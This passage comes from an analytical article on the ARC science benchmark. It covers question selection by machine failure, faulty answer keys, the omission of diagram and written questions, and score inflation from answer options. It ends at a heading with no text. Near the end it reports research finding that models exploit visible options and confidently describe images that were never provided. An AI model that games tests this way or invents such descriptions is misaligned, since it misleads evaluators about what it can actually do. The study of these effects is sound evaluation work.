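Most of the other systems began with a similar search and then processed the sentences it returned. This kind of search ranks each sentence by how closely it resembles the question, so it tends to miss sentences that match only part of the question but together explain the answer. Later steps, however sophisticated, cannot use a fact from the text collection that the search did not return.

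From a sample of questions, Clark and colleagues estimated that the ARC Corpus contains knowledge relevant to about 95% of the Challenge Set. For example, one question asks what will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the answer is competition for food. Few sentences in the corpus connect the two directly, but several describe competition as a threat, and others describe threats as triggers for the response.

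*A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) tested how much the search mattered. DrQA, a neural network that finds answers in text, answered seven of 47 Challenge questions correctly when given sentences from an ordinary search, and 27 when given sentences that people had selected. The network was the same both times, so many of its earlier errors came from the search.

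The result probably overstates what a better search engine could achieve. The people selecting sentences could rewrite the query and use the software to check which option was correct, so they could look for evidence supporting an answer they already knew, which no search engine can do during an exam.

### Does failure mean that a question needs reasoning?

Clark and colleagues described the Challenge Set as questions that appear to need more advanced methods, but acknowledged that their filter only approximately identifies hard questions. A question's inclusion in the set shows only that two particular programs, using one collection of text, did not pick the right option. The programs can fail for several reasons other than a need for reasoning, and a question that does need reasoning can still end up in the Easy Set.

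Take luck first. Suppose neither solver has any useful evidence about a four-option question, and both guess independently. Each is wrong with probability 3/4, so both are wrong with probability 9/16. At least one is right with probability

1 − (3/4)² = 7/16,

or about 44%. Of 1,000 such questions, roughly 440 would end up in the Easy Set, however much reasoning they required. In practice the solvers' errors are not independent, because both use the same text. If they always made the same guess, the figure would be 25%.

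Nobody knows how many Easy questions got there by luck, but the number could be large. Ignoring ties, the scores in the table imply that for about 48% of the Easy Set's test questions, only one of the two solvers was right.

Misleading distractors cause the opposite error, putting simple recall questions in the Challenge Set. One Challenge question asks which element makes up most of the air we breathe: carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or argon. Many students memorise the answer, nitrogen, but texts about air and breathing constantly mention oxygen, which is probably why both solvers failed. Another Challenge question asks only for the name of a worldwide increase in temperature. Such questions may mislead a careless student as well as a word-counting program, but someone who knows the fact hardly needs to reason to answer them.

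Whether a question needs reasoning can also depend on the available text. Boratko and colleagues discuss a question about how giant redwood trees change energy from one form to another. If a system finds a sentence saying that trees change solar energy into chemical energy, it only has to match the words. If the text mentions only plants, the system must also use the fact that trees are plants. A larger text collection could therefore move the question from the Challenge Set to the Easy Set.

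Aristo's later results also weaken the inference. By 2019, its AristoBERT solver scored 57.6% on the Challenge Set and AristoRoBERTa scored 64.6%. Both received sentences found by the retrieval solver, whose failures had helped define the set. They answered most of the questions without a new search method, whether by making better use of those sentences or by relying on their pretraining.

The Easy and Challenge Sets contain nearly the same mix of school grades, so the label "Challenge" is not a measure of how difficult a question is for children. Even for language models, much of the gap in scores between the sets disappears when researchers show the model all the answer options together instead of having it rate each one separately.

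### Where the questions come from

ARC's 21 sources are very unequal in size:

| Source | Challenge Set | Easy Set | Total | Share of source in Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mercury" (anonymous provider) | 1,762 | 3,366 | 5,128 | 34% |
| Massachusetts (MCAS) | 221 | 411 | 632 | 35% |
| New York Regents | 103 | 422 | 525 | 20% |
| TIMSS, an international study | 60 | 151 | 211 | 28% |
| 17 other sources | 444 | 847 | 1,291 | 34% |

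About 66% of the questions come from a single anonymous organisation that gave its exam data to the Allen Institute, which calls it "Mercury". An ARC score therefore depends more on this provider's style of question than on all the named exams combined. Outsiders can read the questions but cannot look up who wrote them, how the provider checked them or how students performed.

Only 103 of the 525 Regents questions are in the Challenge Set, where they make up 4% of the questions. If they were as likely to be there as ARC questions overall, there would be about 175. The difference is much too large to be chance. New York's questions may be more direct, or the web text may have covered their subjects better. The Allen Institute had also been testing both solvers on Regents exams since at least 2016, which may matter too.

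Aristo scored 91.6% on the grade 8 Regents questions in 2019 but only 64.3% on the Challenge Set, partly because the Regents test included many questions that simple programs could answer and the Challenge Set excluded such questions.

### Later research on selecting questions by machine failure

Researchers have since used much stronger systems as filters, which is called adversarial filtering. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting questions that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Such a test leaves out questions that the filtering model got right, so a new system can do well by making different errors, even if it doesn't make fewer. The retrieval solver, for example, jumped to 20.26% even though its overall accuracy had fallen slightly.

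Bowman and Dahl also point out that filtering can remove whole skills from a test if the filtering model already has them. ARC's filters removed many questions that ask for a plainly stated fact. Knowing such facts is part of knowing science, so the Challenge Set alone is a poor sample of what schools teach. Reporting scores on both sets avoids this problem.

Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that any model that makes errors will score zero on a test made up entirely of those errors, and so will a sufficiently similar model, however capable both are. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests cannot measure ability. This applies to ARC's first results because most of the systems began with the same kind of search as one of the filters, so their near-chance scores were partly due to that similarity.

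#### How filtering changes rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effects of filtering four existing tests with each of 18 language models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions, each using a different random portion of the training data. They then removed the test questions that a large enough share of the classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process.

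Stronger filtering models produced harder tests. On one test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, while random guessing would score about 33%.

But the ranking of the models also changed depending on which model had filtered the questions. Almost every model fell, often by several places, when the researchers had filtered the questions with the same pretrained model. Some of this instability was to be expected, because a few lucky answers can reorder the models when all the scores are close to chance.

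ARC is less vulnerable to this now than it was in 2018. Its filters were simple programs that worked very differently from current language models, so they give no obvious advantage to one language model over another. The Challenge Set is therefore fairer for comparing two language models from 2026 than for comparing a 2018 search-based system with a language model.

#### How filtering concentrates faulty questions

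Phang and colleagues also found that filtering tended to keep questions on which human annotators had disagreed. They could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A filter will usually keep a question with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys and a filter keeps all 20. If it also keeps a third of the other questions, roughly as ARC's filters did, those 20 will be about 6% of the filtered set. If a stricter filter keeps all 20 but only a tenth of the others, their share rises to 17%.

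*Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), shows how serious this problem can become. Its makers selected questions that leading language models had failed to answer, and they acknowledged that this partly explained the low initial scores. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 2,500 questions and could confirm only 668 as correct without changes, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The average accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong.

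ARC probably has a much lower error rate, because its questions are simpler and come from exams written for real students. But *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses language models to look for faults in multiple-choice questions, flagged two or more writing flaws in 43% of the ARC questions it checked. These questions were slightly harder for language models than the others, so poor wording may explain some of the difficulty.

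People's answers can help distinguish hard questions from flawed ones. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a score that rises when people do better than models on a question, but falls when skilled people disagree about the answer.

Agreement among models can also help identify questions whose answer keys may be wrong. In a study of four medical benchmarks, *From Small to Large* (2026) identified 107 questions on which all twelve models' answers differed from the key. On 94 of them, at least eight models chose the same answer. Because models can make the same mistake, the study marked these questions for review and did not declare the keys wrong. The same check would be quick on ARC, because the best small models of 2026 miss so few Challenge questions that a person could reread all the missed ones in an afternoon.

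## Leaving out questions with diagrams

The Easy and Challenge Sets have one thing in common: neither contains a question with a diagram. The Allen Institute left those questions out of ARC, and Aristo's Regents scores leave them out too. This removes a large part of the exam, because New York's examiners use diagrams heavily. Clark and colleagues estimated the make-up of the older Regents exams:

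| Exam | Multiple-choice, no diagram | Multiple-choice, with diagram | Written answer, no diagram | Written answer, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 | 45% | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| Grade 8 | 25% | 25% | 5% | 45% |
| Grade 12 | 40% | 25% | 15% | 20% |

The percentages are rounded, but the grade 8 figure fits the 2023 exam, where 22 of the 85 questions (26%) were multiple-choice without a diagram. The two diagram columns add up to half the questions at grade 4, 70% at grade 8 and 45% at grade 12. Dropping questions with written answers, which often call for an explanation, removed only another 5% of questions at grade 8.

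### How much of the exam a score covers

Suppose one part of an exam makes up a fraction c of the questions, and a system answers a fraction p of that part correctly. If it got everything else wrong, its score on the whole exam would be cp. If it got everything else right, the score would be

cp + (1 − c).

Aristo scored 91.6% on about a quarter of the grade 8 exam. Its score on the whole exam could therefore be anywhere from about 23%, if it got every omitted question wrong, to about 98%, if it got them all right. At grade 12, it scored 83% on about two-fifths of the questions, which gives a range from 33% to 93%. The range is always as wide as the share of questions left out, however well the system does on the rest.

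Aristo itself could not have scored near the top of the grade 8 range. It could only choose among options, and about half the exam required written answers, so it could score at most about 48%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions with diagrams would have added about 6 points, for a total of 29%.

These figures are shares of questions, not of marks. New York also counted laboratory work towards a student's result, so the figures cannot be compared directly with its pass marks.

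### Two views from the same group

In 2019, Clark and colleagues wrote that diagram questions were "outside of our focus on language and reasoning" and named them as a topic for future work. Three years earlier, Clark and Etzioni had included diagrams in the challenge they set for AI because diagrams are common in tests and because "spatial interpretation and reasoning is such a fundamental aspect of intelligence".

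The two positions can be reconciled, because the 2016 article set a goal for the whole field, while the 2019 paper described one system whose parts all worked on text. The 2016 article also already reported Aristo's scores only on questions without diagrams, which it described as the easier ones.

But leaving out diagrams weakens one of Clark and Etzioni's arguments for using exams. Some critics worried that a program could pass by searching for text or counting words. Clark and Etzioni replied, in part, that 45% to 65% of Regents science questions, depending on the exam, contain a diagram that students need, and that a search engine could not answer those questions reliably. The 91.6% score comes entirely from the other questions, so this reply does not apply to it.

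Leaving out questions with diagrams also leaves some skills untested. Clark and Etzioni's examples of diagrams include sketches, maps, graphs, tables and schematic drawings such as food chains. To use them, students must recognise what a sketch shows, match words in the question to places in the picture, and sometimes read numbers from a graph for a calculation.

In one example, students see a drawing of a plant with lettered parts and choose the letter that points to the part that takes in water and nutrients. They must know that roots do this and also find the letter that points to the roots in the drawing.

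Another question offers three drawings of an insect's life cycle. All three contain the same four words (egg, larva, pupa and adult) and differ only in how the stages are arranged. Aristo's co-occurrence solver compares the words in the options, so it would have had almost no basis for choosing between them.

Tables are a borderline case. The University of the State of New York's *Living Environment* (2025), a high-school biology exam in the old format, has a question about crickets with a mutation that silences their song. A table shows that parasitic fly larvae infested 30% of the normal crickets but only 0.8% of those with the mutation. A language model can read that table as text, so researchers must decide whether it counts as a diagram.

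### Programs that read diagrams

In 2016, other researchers at the Allen Institute released AI2D, a collection of about 5,000 grade-school science diagrams with some 15,000 multiple-choice questions. People had marked the parts of each diagram and the relationships between them, so a program could learn to find the labels, arrows and objects, link them into a network, and use the network to answer questions. In a food web, for example, the program would have to identify the arrow joining the grass to the rabbit before it could predict what happens when the grass dies.

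Textbook Question Answering followed in 2017. It paired more than 1,000 middle-school science lessons with about 26,000 questions, many of which used diagrams. A system had to interpret the question and find the relevant passage or picture in the lesson.

Vision-language models have since replaced these specialised programs. They convert an image into lists of numbers that a language model can process along with the question's words, so one model handles photographs, graphs and text. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 75.3% on AI2D's test questions, and InternLM2-XC2, a much smaller open model, scored 81.4%.

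*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 newer models on 18 collections of questions with images. It grouped AI2D with OCRBench, a test of reading printed text in pictures, and the models averaged about 82% on this group. It then removed questions that models could answer without the image, questions that nearly every model got right, and faulty questions. The average fell to 56.4% on the remaining questions, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 82.3%.

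Yuan and colleagues also ran five of the models with different amounts of reasoning before each answer. Moving from the lowest to the highest setting raised the average score on mathematics and science questions from 38.9% to 49.1%, but the average on diagrams and printed text rose only from 64.3% to 66.2%. They concluded that performance on visual tasks depends more on how well the models take in the image than on how long they reason about it. Stronger models have come out since and have probably beaten these scores.

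### Answering without the image

A high score on diagram questions doesn't show that a model can read diagrams if it could have answered without them, and on a school exam it often could. In the first part of the 2025 *Living Environment* exam, five of the 30 questions come with a picture, but a student who knows the biology could answer all five without looking at the pictures. One question, about what will happen to insect numbers if the trees that warblers nest in die, has a picture of a Blackburnian warbler. Another has a picture of a wildebeest next to a description of how lions hunt on dark nights.

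Researchers can measure how common this is by deleting the images and asking the same questions. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports scores with and without images on AI2D and on ScienceQA, another collection of school science questions:

| Model | AI2D, no image | AI2D, with image | ScienceQA, no image | ScienceQA, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
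| Random choice | 23.8% | n/a | 24.2% | n/a |
| GPT-4V | 62.5% | 75.3% | 68.2% | 81.4% |
| GeminiPro-Vision | 54.5% | 68.0% | 66.3% | 80.6% |
| InternLM2-XC2 | 63.3% | 81.4% | 71.9% | 96.7% |
| Yi-VL | 59.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 75.3% |

On AI2D, the diagrams added only 13 percentage points to GPT-4V's score and 6 to Yi-VL's. After a correction for guessing, the scores imply that GPT-4V could answer about 51% of the questions when the diagrams were removed and 68% when they were included.

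Some questions with diagrams can be answered without looking at the diagram. The wording may give the answer away, as in a question from another benchmark that asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle". Other questions need only general knowledge, such as one that comes with a map and asks for the capital of Nebraska. A better question would ask for the capital of the state highlighted on the map.

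GPT-4 Turbo, a text-only model, scored 59.7% on AI2D. If Aristo had done as well on the grade 8 multiple-choice questions with diagrams, it would have gained 15 points and scored about 38% on the whole exam. It would probably have done worse, because GPT-4 Turbo is a much stronger language model.

#### How many questions can models answer blind?

The number of questions that can be answered without their images depends heavily on the rule used to count them. The 2024 study gave eight text-only models the questions without images and counted a question as not needing its image if at least six models got it right. This was true of 46.2% of AI2D questions and 57.2% of ScienceQA questions. Luck explains very little of this, because if all eight models guessed independently among four options, six or more would be right on only about 0.4% of questions.

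*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a similar-looking figure for a mixture of visual questions: at least one of five models was right without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions, or 46.1%. This rule is much more lenient. Five models guessing independently among four options would produce at least one correct answer on

1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 76%

of questions. The real models fell below that partly because many of the questions had no options to guess from, and because one model, GPT-5.5, usually returned an empty answer when it had no image. The 46.1% is therefore a poor guide to how many of the questions a model could reliably answer blind.

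Yuan and colleagues instead gave five small models each question eight times without its image and averaged the results. The average score on AI2D was 66.7%, the highest of the 18 collections. Although these were not the leading models of 2026, their average was higher than GPT-4V's score without images two years earlier. As models learn more science, or see more of the test questions in training, they need the diagrams less, so any fixed list of questions that require an image will soon become inaccurate.

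Using this test, Yuan and colleagues removed 40.7% of the questions in their 18 collections. After all their filters, scores fell by 20.3 points on average. That drop overstates the effect of unnecessary images, because one filter removed questions that nearly all models got right. The original scores still exaggerated how well models read images, but the ranking of the 27 models hardly changed after filtering.

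#### Knowledge, leaks and habits of the question writers

A model that answers correctly without the image may know the science, or it may have seen the question in training. To check for leaked questions, the 2024 study compared vision-language models with the text-only models they were built on. Monkey-Chat scored 56.8% on AI2D without images, while its text-only base, Qwen-7B, scored 42.6%. Neither model saw the diagrams during the test, so the study attributed gaps like this to test questions in the vision-language models' additional training data.

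This may be only part of the explanation. When Qwen-7B received two solved examples first, its score rose to 50.0%, which closed about half the gap with Monkey-Chat. Solved examples mainly show a model what kind of answer to give, and Monkey-Chat would have learned that from its later training too.

College-level tests have the same weakness. *MMMU* (2023) is a collection of about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, with images such as charts, maps and chemical structures. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), from the same developers, reported that text-only models could answer some of these questions. It explained that some had little to do with their images. For others, a person would need the image, but a model could pick the right option using its own knowledge and patterns among the options. *MMMU-Pro* removed the questions that text-only models could answer and added more wrong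 options to the rest.

Models can still earn much of their score on image benchmarks without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models, two from Google and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic, on six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro. For each model and benchmark, they divided the score without images by the score with them. The models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests at the upper end.

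The ratio of a model's score without images to its score with them understates how much images help, because both scores include lucky guesses. A model that scores 50% with images and 25%, the chance level, without them would have a ratio of 50%, even though it could only guess without the images. For GPT-4V on AI2D, the ratio is 83%, or 75% after correcting both scores for guessing.

Asadi and colleagues also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when they told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Researchers who warn a model about the missing image may therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without it.

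When the models were not warned about missing images, they often described pictures that did not exist. On a separate set of questions about images that were not provided, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. A correct answer with a convincing explanation, such as "the arrow leads from the grass to the rabbit", is therefore weak evidence that a model read the diagram.

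In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model on the training questions of a chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, the model beat every leading vision-language model they tried and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Keeping the test questions separate did not prevent this, because both sets had the same patterns in their wording. School exams could have similar patterns, since the same organisation writes them every year.

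Test writers can create questions that do need the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a benchmark with questions generated from the contents of each image. On its easiest type of question, six open models scored 34 to 61 percentage points lower without the images. Some developers now run this check routinely. For example, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish-language test of vision-language models, includes a run with the same prompts and scoring rules but no images.

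### The redesigned Regents exams

New York's redesign of its high-school Regents science exams, first used in June 2025, makes it harder to separate text questions from the rest. According to the University of the State of New York's *Educator Guide to the Regents Examination in Life Science* (2024), every question belongs to a cluster about one natural phenomenon. Each cluster has several pieces of source material, such as passages, data tables, graphs, diagrams and photographs, and students will probably see more of this material than in earlier exams. About 60% of the questions are multiple-choice and 40% need a written answer.

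The first biology exam, the University of the State of New York's *Life Science* (2025), has 30 multiple-choice and 18 written questions in nine clusters. One cluster begins with reports of frogs growing extra legs. Students first choose a question that would help show whether an inherited mutation was the cause. They then learn that the cause was a parasite, see its life cycle in a diagram, and read about the genes that control leg growth. By the end of the cluster, they are comparing the genes and body plans of lobsters, bees and grasshoppers.

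About half of the 30 multiple-choice questions could still appear in a text-only test. Seven make sense with no source material. In one, students choose the evidence that would support a pattern in the evolution of front limbs, and the answer is a similarity in the genes that control fins and limbs. About eight more need only a written passage, such as a description of how red blood cells carry water. The other 15 refer to a diagram, graph or table. In one of these, students compare drawings of the kidney tubules of a fish and a land mammal to explain why longer tubules evolved.

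Stand-alone questions make up about 15% of the exam, or 31% if researchers also supply the passages, though another reader might classify a few questions differently. Diagram-free multiple-choice questions made up about 40% of the older grade 12 exams. The old *Living Environment* exam, which some students took a week later in June 2025, opens with 30 multiple-choice questions, 25 of which have no picture.

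A test of only the stand-alone questions would also be too small to be useful. With seven questions, each answer changes the score by about 14 points. At seven per exam, researchers would need 17 exams to match the 119 questions in Aristo's grade 8 test set.

The first new earth science exam uses even more visual material. NY Science Standards Wiki's *June 2025 Earth and Space Science Exam* lists 30 multiple-choice and 18 written questions in ten clusters. Most of the early questions in the exam itself, the University of the State of New York's *Earth and Space Sciences* (2025), refer to a model, graph or table. For the first question, students must mark the Sun's position with an X on a chart of stars, so a program would have to mark the image as well as read it. Students also get a separate booklet of reference tables, which a fair test of AI would have to include.

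Some questions that refer to a diagram can be answered without it. One earth science question tells students to use a labelled drawing of the Sun to put five of its layers in order, but anyone who has memorised the order can ignore the drawing. Another refers to a model of the solar system and asks how fast a new planet between Mercury and Venus would move. The answer follows from the rule that planets closer to the Sun travel faster. Only a test with the images removed would show how much an AI system's score on the new exams depends on seeing them.

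The cluster format seems likely to continue. NY Science Standards Wiki's *June 2026 Biology Regents Exam* lists 32 multiple-choice and 17 written questions in eleven clusters. Problem-Attic's *Question Clusters, NY Regents Exams for Science*, a guide for teachers who assemble tests from past questions, notes that teachers could once select questions in almost any order. Now the order matters, and certain questions need specific source material. Researchers who copy out single questions, as ARC's makers did, will lose this context. It would be better to give a model each complete cluster, with its images and its questions in their original order.

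### Text-only scores today

Text-only tests are still common, although leading models can now read images. Every ARC score comes from a text-only test. In Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test, about 14% of the questions require an image, and some published scores cover only the rest.

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) ranks models separately on those questions, so readers can compare models that process only text, such as DeepSeek-R1, with models that also read images. In April 2025, the best score was 18.57%, with a margin of 1.57 points. Models have improved greatly since then. If the text questions make up 86% of the exam, that model's score on the whole exam would lie between 16% and 30%. This range is 14 points wide, compared with 75 for Aristo on the grade 8 Regents exam, because a much smaller share of the questions is left out.

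Scale AI puts "Text Only" in the title of the ranking, so readers are unlikely to mistake its figures for scores on the full test. Clark and colleagues called their paper *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, but readers have to read the abstract to learn that the "A" is for multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

"Text only" can mean that researchers dropped the questions with images, as the Aristo team did, or that they kept those questions and removed the images, as in the experiments on AI2D. The first kind of score measures how well a model answers text questions, and the second measures how well it manages without information that the examiners supplied. A useful label would include the kind of score, the number of questions and the share of the exam they represent. Aristo's could be "91.6% on 119 multiple-choice questions without diagrams, a type that makes up about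 a quarter of the grade 8 exam."

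## Leaving out questions that need a written answer

Aristo's 91.6% also leaves out every question that students answer in their own words, which is about half of the grade 8 exam. Clark and colleagues gave two reasons in 2019. First, only 38 of the 482 direct-answer questions in thirteen years of grade 8 exams remained once they had removed those with diagrams. Second, these questions are complex because they often require students to explain something or combine several facts.

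Rarity is a fair reason to leave out written questions at grade 8, where 38 questions in 13 years come to about three per exam, but a poor one at grade 12. The team estimates that direct-answer questions make up 35% of the grade 12 exam, and that those without diagrams make up 15% of the exam. That is three diagram-free written questions for every eight diagram-free multiple-choice ones. Aristo's collection includes 1,579 multiple-choice questions from grade 12, so the same exams probably contained about 590 written questions that a text-only system could have tried. That is more than all the grade 4 and grade 8 Regents questions in the collection combined.

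The remaining reason is complexity, which could mean that the questions are hard to mark or hard to answer. Marking was hardly an obstacle at grade 8, since one teacher could mark 38 answers in an afternoon. Answering was the real difficulty, because Aristo could only choose among options and direct-answer questions don't provide any. To answer the 2023 question about bean plants, for example, a program would have to come up with the idea of a comparison group instead of just recognising it in a list of options.

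### What the options give a system

A system taking a multiple-choice test only has to rank the options. One grade 8 question asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. The options are that they gain mass, contain less energy, move more rapidly or increase in volume. If AristoRoBERTa gave "move more rapidly" a probability of 28% and each of the others 24%, it would get full credit, just as it would with 99%.

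Weak evidence can therefore go a long way. Suppose a system has a clue that rules out each wrong answer half the time, and it guesses among the answers that are left. If there are k possible answers and each wrong one survives with probability s, the system will be right, on average, on a fraction

(1 − (1 − s)^k) / (ks)

of the questions. With four options and s = 1/2, that is 47%. If the system has to choose among 100 plausible answers of its own, the same clue gets it only 2%.

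The options also show what kind of answer the examiner wants and how specific it should be. Many questions make little sense without that information, as researchers at the Allen Institute found when they tried to remove the options from ARC.

### Turning ARC into direct-answer questions

Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?*, describe the result, a collection called ARC-DA. They started with all 7,787 ARC questions and worked in four steps:

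1. They removed questions containing phrases that usually point to the options, such as "which of", "best" or "conclusion". This eliminated about half of the collection.
2. They gave each remaining question to five crowdworkers, people doing small online tasks for pay. The workers answered in their own words and noted whether the question had one answer, several, many or none.
3. They kept a question only if at least two workers answered it and at least two of the answers shared a meaningful word. About another tenth of the collection failed this test.
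4. Expert reviewers at the institute dropped questions that were still too open, such as "Name an insect." They also corrected the lists of accepted answers and turned unfinished sentences into questions.

Only 2,985 questions, or 38%, remained. They have 8,436 accepted answers, nearly three per question, and the average answer is about two words long.

#### Which questions need their options

The question "What best describes skin?" has the options stiff, flexible, brittle and hard. With these options, a student can see that the question is about how skin bends. Without them, "soft", "waterproof" and "an organ" are all good answers, so the question was left out.

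Another question asks what many animals depend on plants for, and the options are shelter, pollination, seed dispersal and sunlight. The answer is shelter. Most people would say food, which is true but not among the options. ARC-DA keeps the question without the options and accepts both answers. Under the original answer key, a system that answered "food" would have lost the point.

Removing the options can also make a question easier. One question asks what water freezing is an example of, and the options include both a liquid changing to a solid and a solid changing to a liquid. A student has to get the direction right. ARC-DA also accepts "state change", which is equally true of melting, so a system can get the point without knowing the direction. Because removing the options can make a question easier or harder, Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues merged the Easy and Challenge Sets.

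#### Scores with and without options

The best system was a version of UnifiedQA, a language model built to handle several question formats. The researchers fine-tuned it on ARC-DA and the original ARC, and gave it ten retrieved sentences with each question. It scored 81% on the 1,397 test questions, based on crowdworkers' ratings of its answers. One of the researchers marked its answers to the 338 dev questions as an examiner might, and gave it 85.9%. UnifiedQA scored 92.6% on the multiple-choice versions of the test questions even before it was trained on ARC-DA.

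The drop from 92.6% to 81% exaggerates how much the answer options help. After correction for guessing, the multiple-choice score is 90.1%. The crowdworkers rated each answer on a five-step scale that gave "agree" only 0.75 of a point, and the researchers estimated that perfect answers would score only around 90%. The expert's 85.9% is probably closer to what a teacher would give, and is only about four points below the corrected score. With 338 questions, a difference of that size could be mostly due to chance.

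#### Why counting shared words misleads

Human marking is slow, so the researchers also tried two automatic scores. The simpler one, F1, compares the words in a system's answer with those in an accepted answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the system's words that appear in the accepted answer, and R is the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the system's. If the accepted answer is "from liquid to solid" and the system writes "from solid to liquid", all four words match, so F1 is 100%, although the system's answer describes melting instead of freezing. The other score, ROUGE-L, accounts for word order by using the longest series of words that both answers contain in the same order, but it still gives this wrong answer 50%.

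Correct answers can lose points too. If the accepted answer is "shelter" and a system writes "shelter from rain and predators", only one of the five words matches and F1 is 33%. An answer that uses a synonym missing from the list scores zero. On the test set, the best system scored 61.4% on F1 and 63.2% on ROUGE-L, far below the 81% that people scored.

#### A selected sample

The remaining questions differ from ARC as a whole. The phrase filter removed many questions that ask students to compare things, including some that people can answer without seeing the answer options. It would probably have removed the roller-skating question, which asks for the best surface, although "a smooth road" is a good answer. The agreement rule then favoured questions with short, familiar answers on which untrained adults agree.

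UnifiedQA's scores suggest that the questions that were kept are also easier. After additional training on ARC-DA, it scored 92.7% on the full Easy Set and 81.4% on the full Challenge Set, or 89% overall. That is lower than the 92.6% it scored on the kept questions before this training, which should have improved its score.

Using labels that Boratko and colleagues had given to a sample of questions, Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues found that ARC-DA involves roughly the same kinds of knowledge and reasoning as ARC. But even a perfect score on ARC-DA would be little evidence of how well a system would do on the written part of a Regents exam, where students often have to explain something in a sentence or more.

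### How much options help newer models

Language models can write fluent answers, so researchers can now give them the same questions with and without answer options. Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024) did this with ARC in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*. OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from 95.5% with options to 82.7% without them, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus fell from 97.5% to 75.5%.

Some of that drop probably comes from the questions. Myrzakhan and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide which ones could stand alone, and it kept 3,118 of 3,428, or 91%, compared with 38% in ARC-DA. ARC-DA's phrase filter was too strict, but keeping 91% suggests that many questions with several good answers remained. GPT-4 also marked the answers by comparing them only with the original correct option, so it could easily have marked "food" wrong where the key said "shelter". Claude 3 Opus even finished behind the much weaker GPT-3.5,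 which scored 78.4%, and it is hard to believe that weaker science knowledge was the reason.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had two people check questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept only questions specific enough to have a single answer without the options, and dropped more than half. On the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions, accuracy still fell by more than 20% across models when the models had to answer without the options, and the best model scored about 60%. The ranking of the models also changed.

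Calculation problems avoid most disputes about wording. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 670 university-level problems about the atmosphere, either by choosing an option or by writing a short program that computed the answer. They accepted any result within 20% of the correct value. Even so, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 94.5% when choosing an option to 61.9% when writing a program, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 80.1% to 53.0%.

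| Study | Model | With options | Corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues, ARC-DA | UnifiedQA | 92.6% | 90.1% | 81% (crowd), 85.9% (expert, dev set) |
| Myrzakhan and colleagues, ARC | GPT-4 | 95.5% | 94.1% | 82.7% |
| Myrzakhan and colleagues, ARC | Claude 3 Opus | 97.5% | 96.7% | 75.5% |
| Ran and colleagues, atmospheric science | GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% |
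| Ran and colleagues, atmospheric science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% |

Faulty answer keys account for part of the gap in the atmospheric problems. A model that computes the right value gets no credit if the key is wrong, but when it can see the options, it may still pick the one marked correct. Ran and colleagues found faults in 19 of the 67 templates behind the questions. After they removed these, the gap across six models, adjusted for guessing, shrank from 20–39 points to 12–27 points.

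#### How models use the options

In some of the responses that Ran and colleagues read, the model computed a wrong value that was not among the answer options, then chose the nearest one. Chandak and colleagues saw models redo a problem, or go through the options one at a time, when their first answer did not match any of them. A student can do the same, but a scientist doing a calculation has no list of options to check the result against.

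Picking the nearest option explained only a minority of the gains in a larger study. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including ARC. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning. Reasoning models got some questions right only when given the options, and on about 23% of these they had chosen the option nearest to their own answer. The study marked free answers with fixed matching rules, which may have rejected some correct ones, so the true gap could be smaller.

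They also tried having models reason before seeing the options. Multiple-choice scores were then a good guide to how well the models did without options. Researchers who want the convenience of multiple-choice marking could use this method, as long as the model cannot start reasoning again once it sees the options.

#### School-level questions

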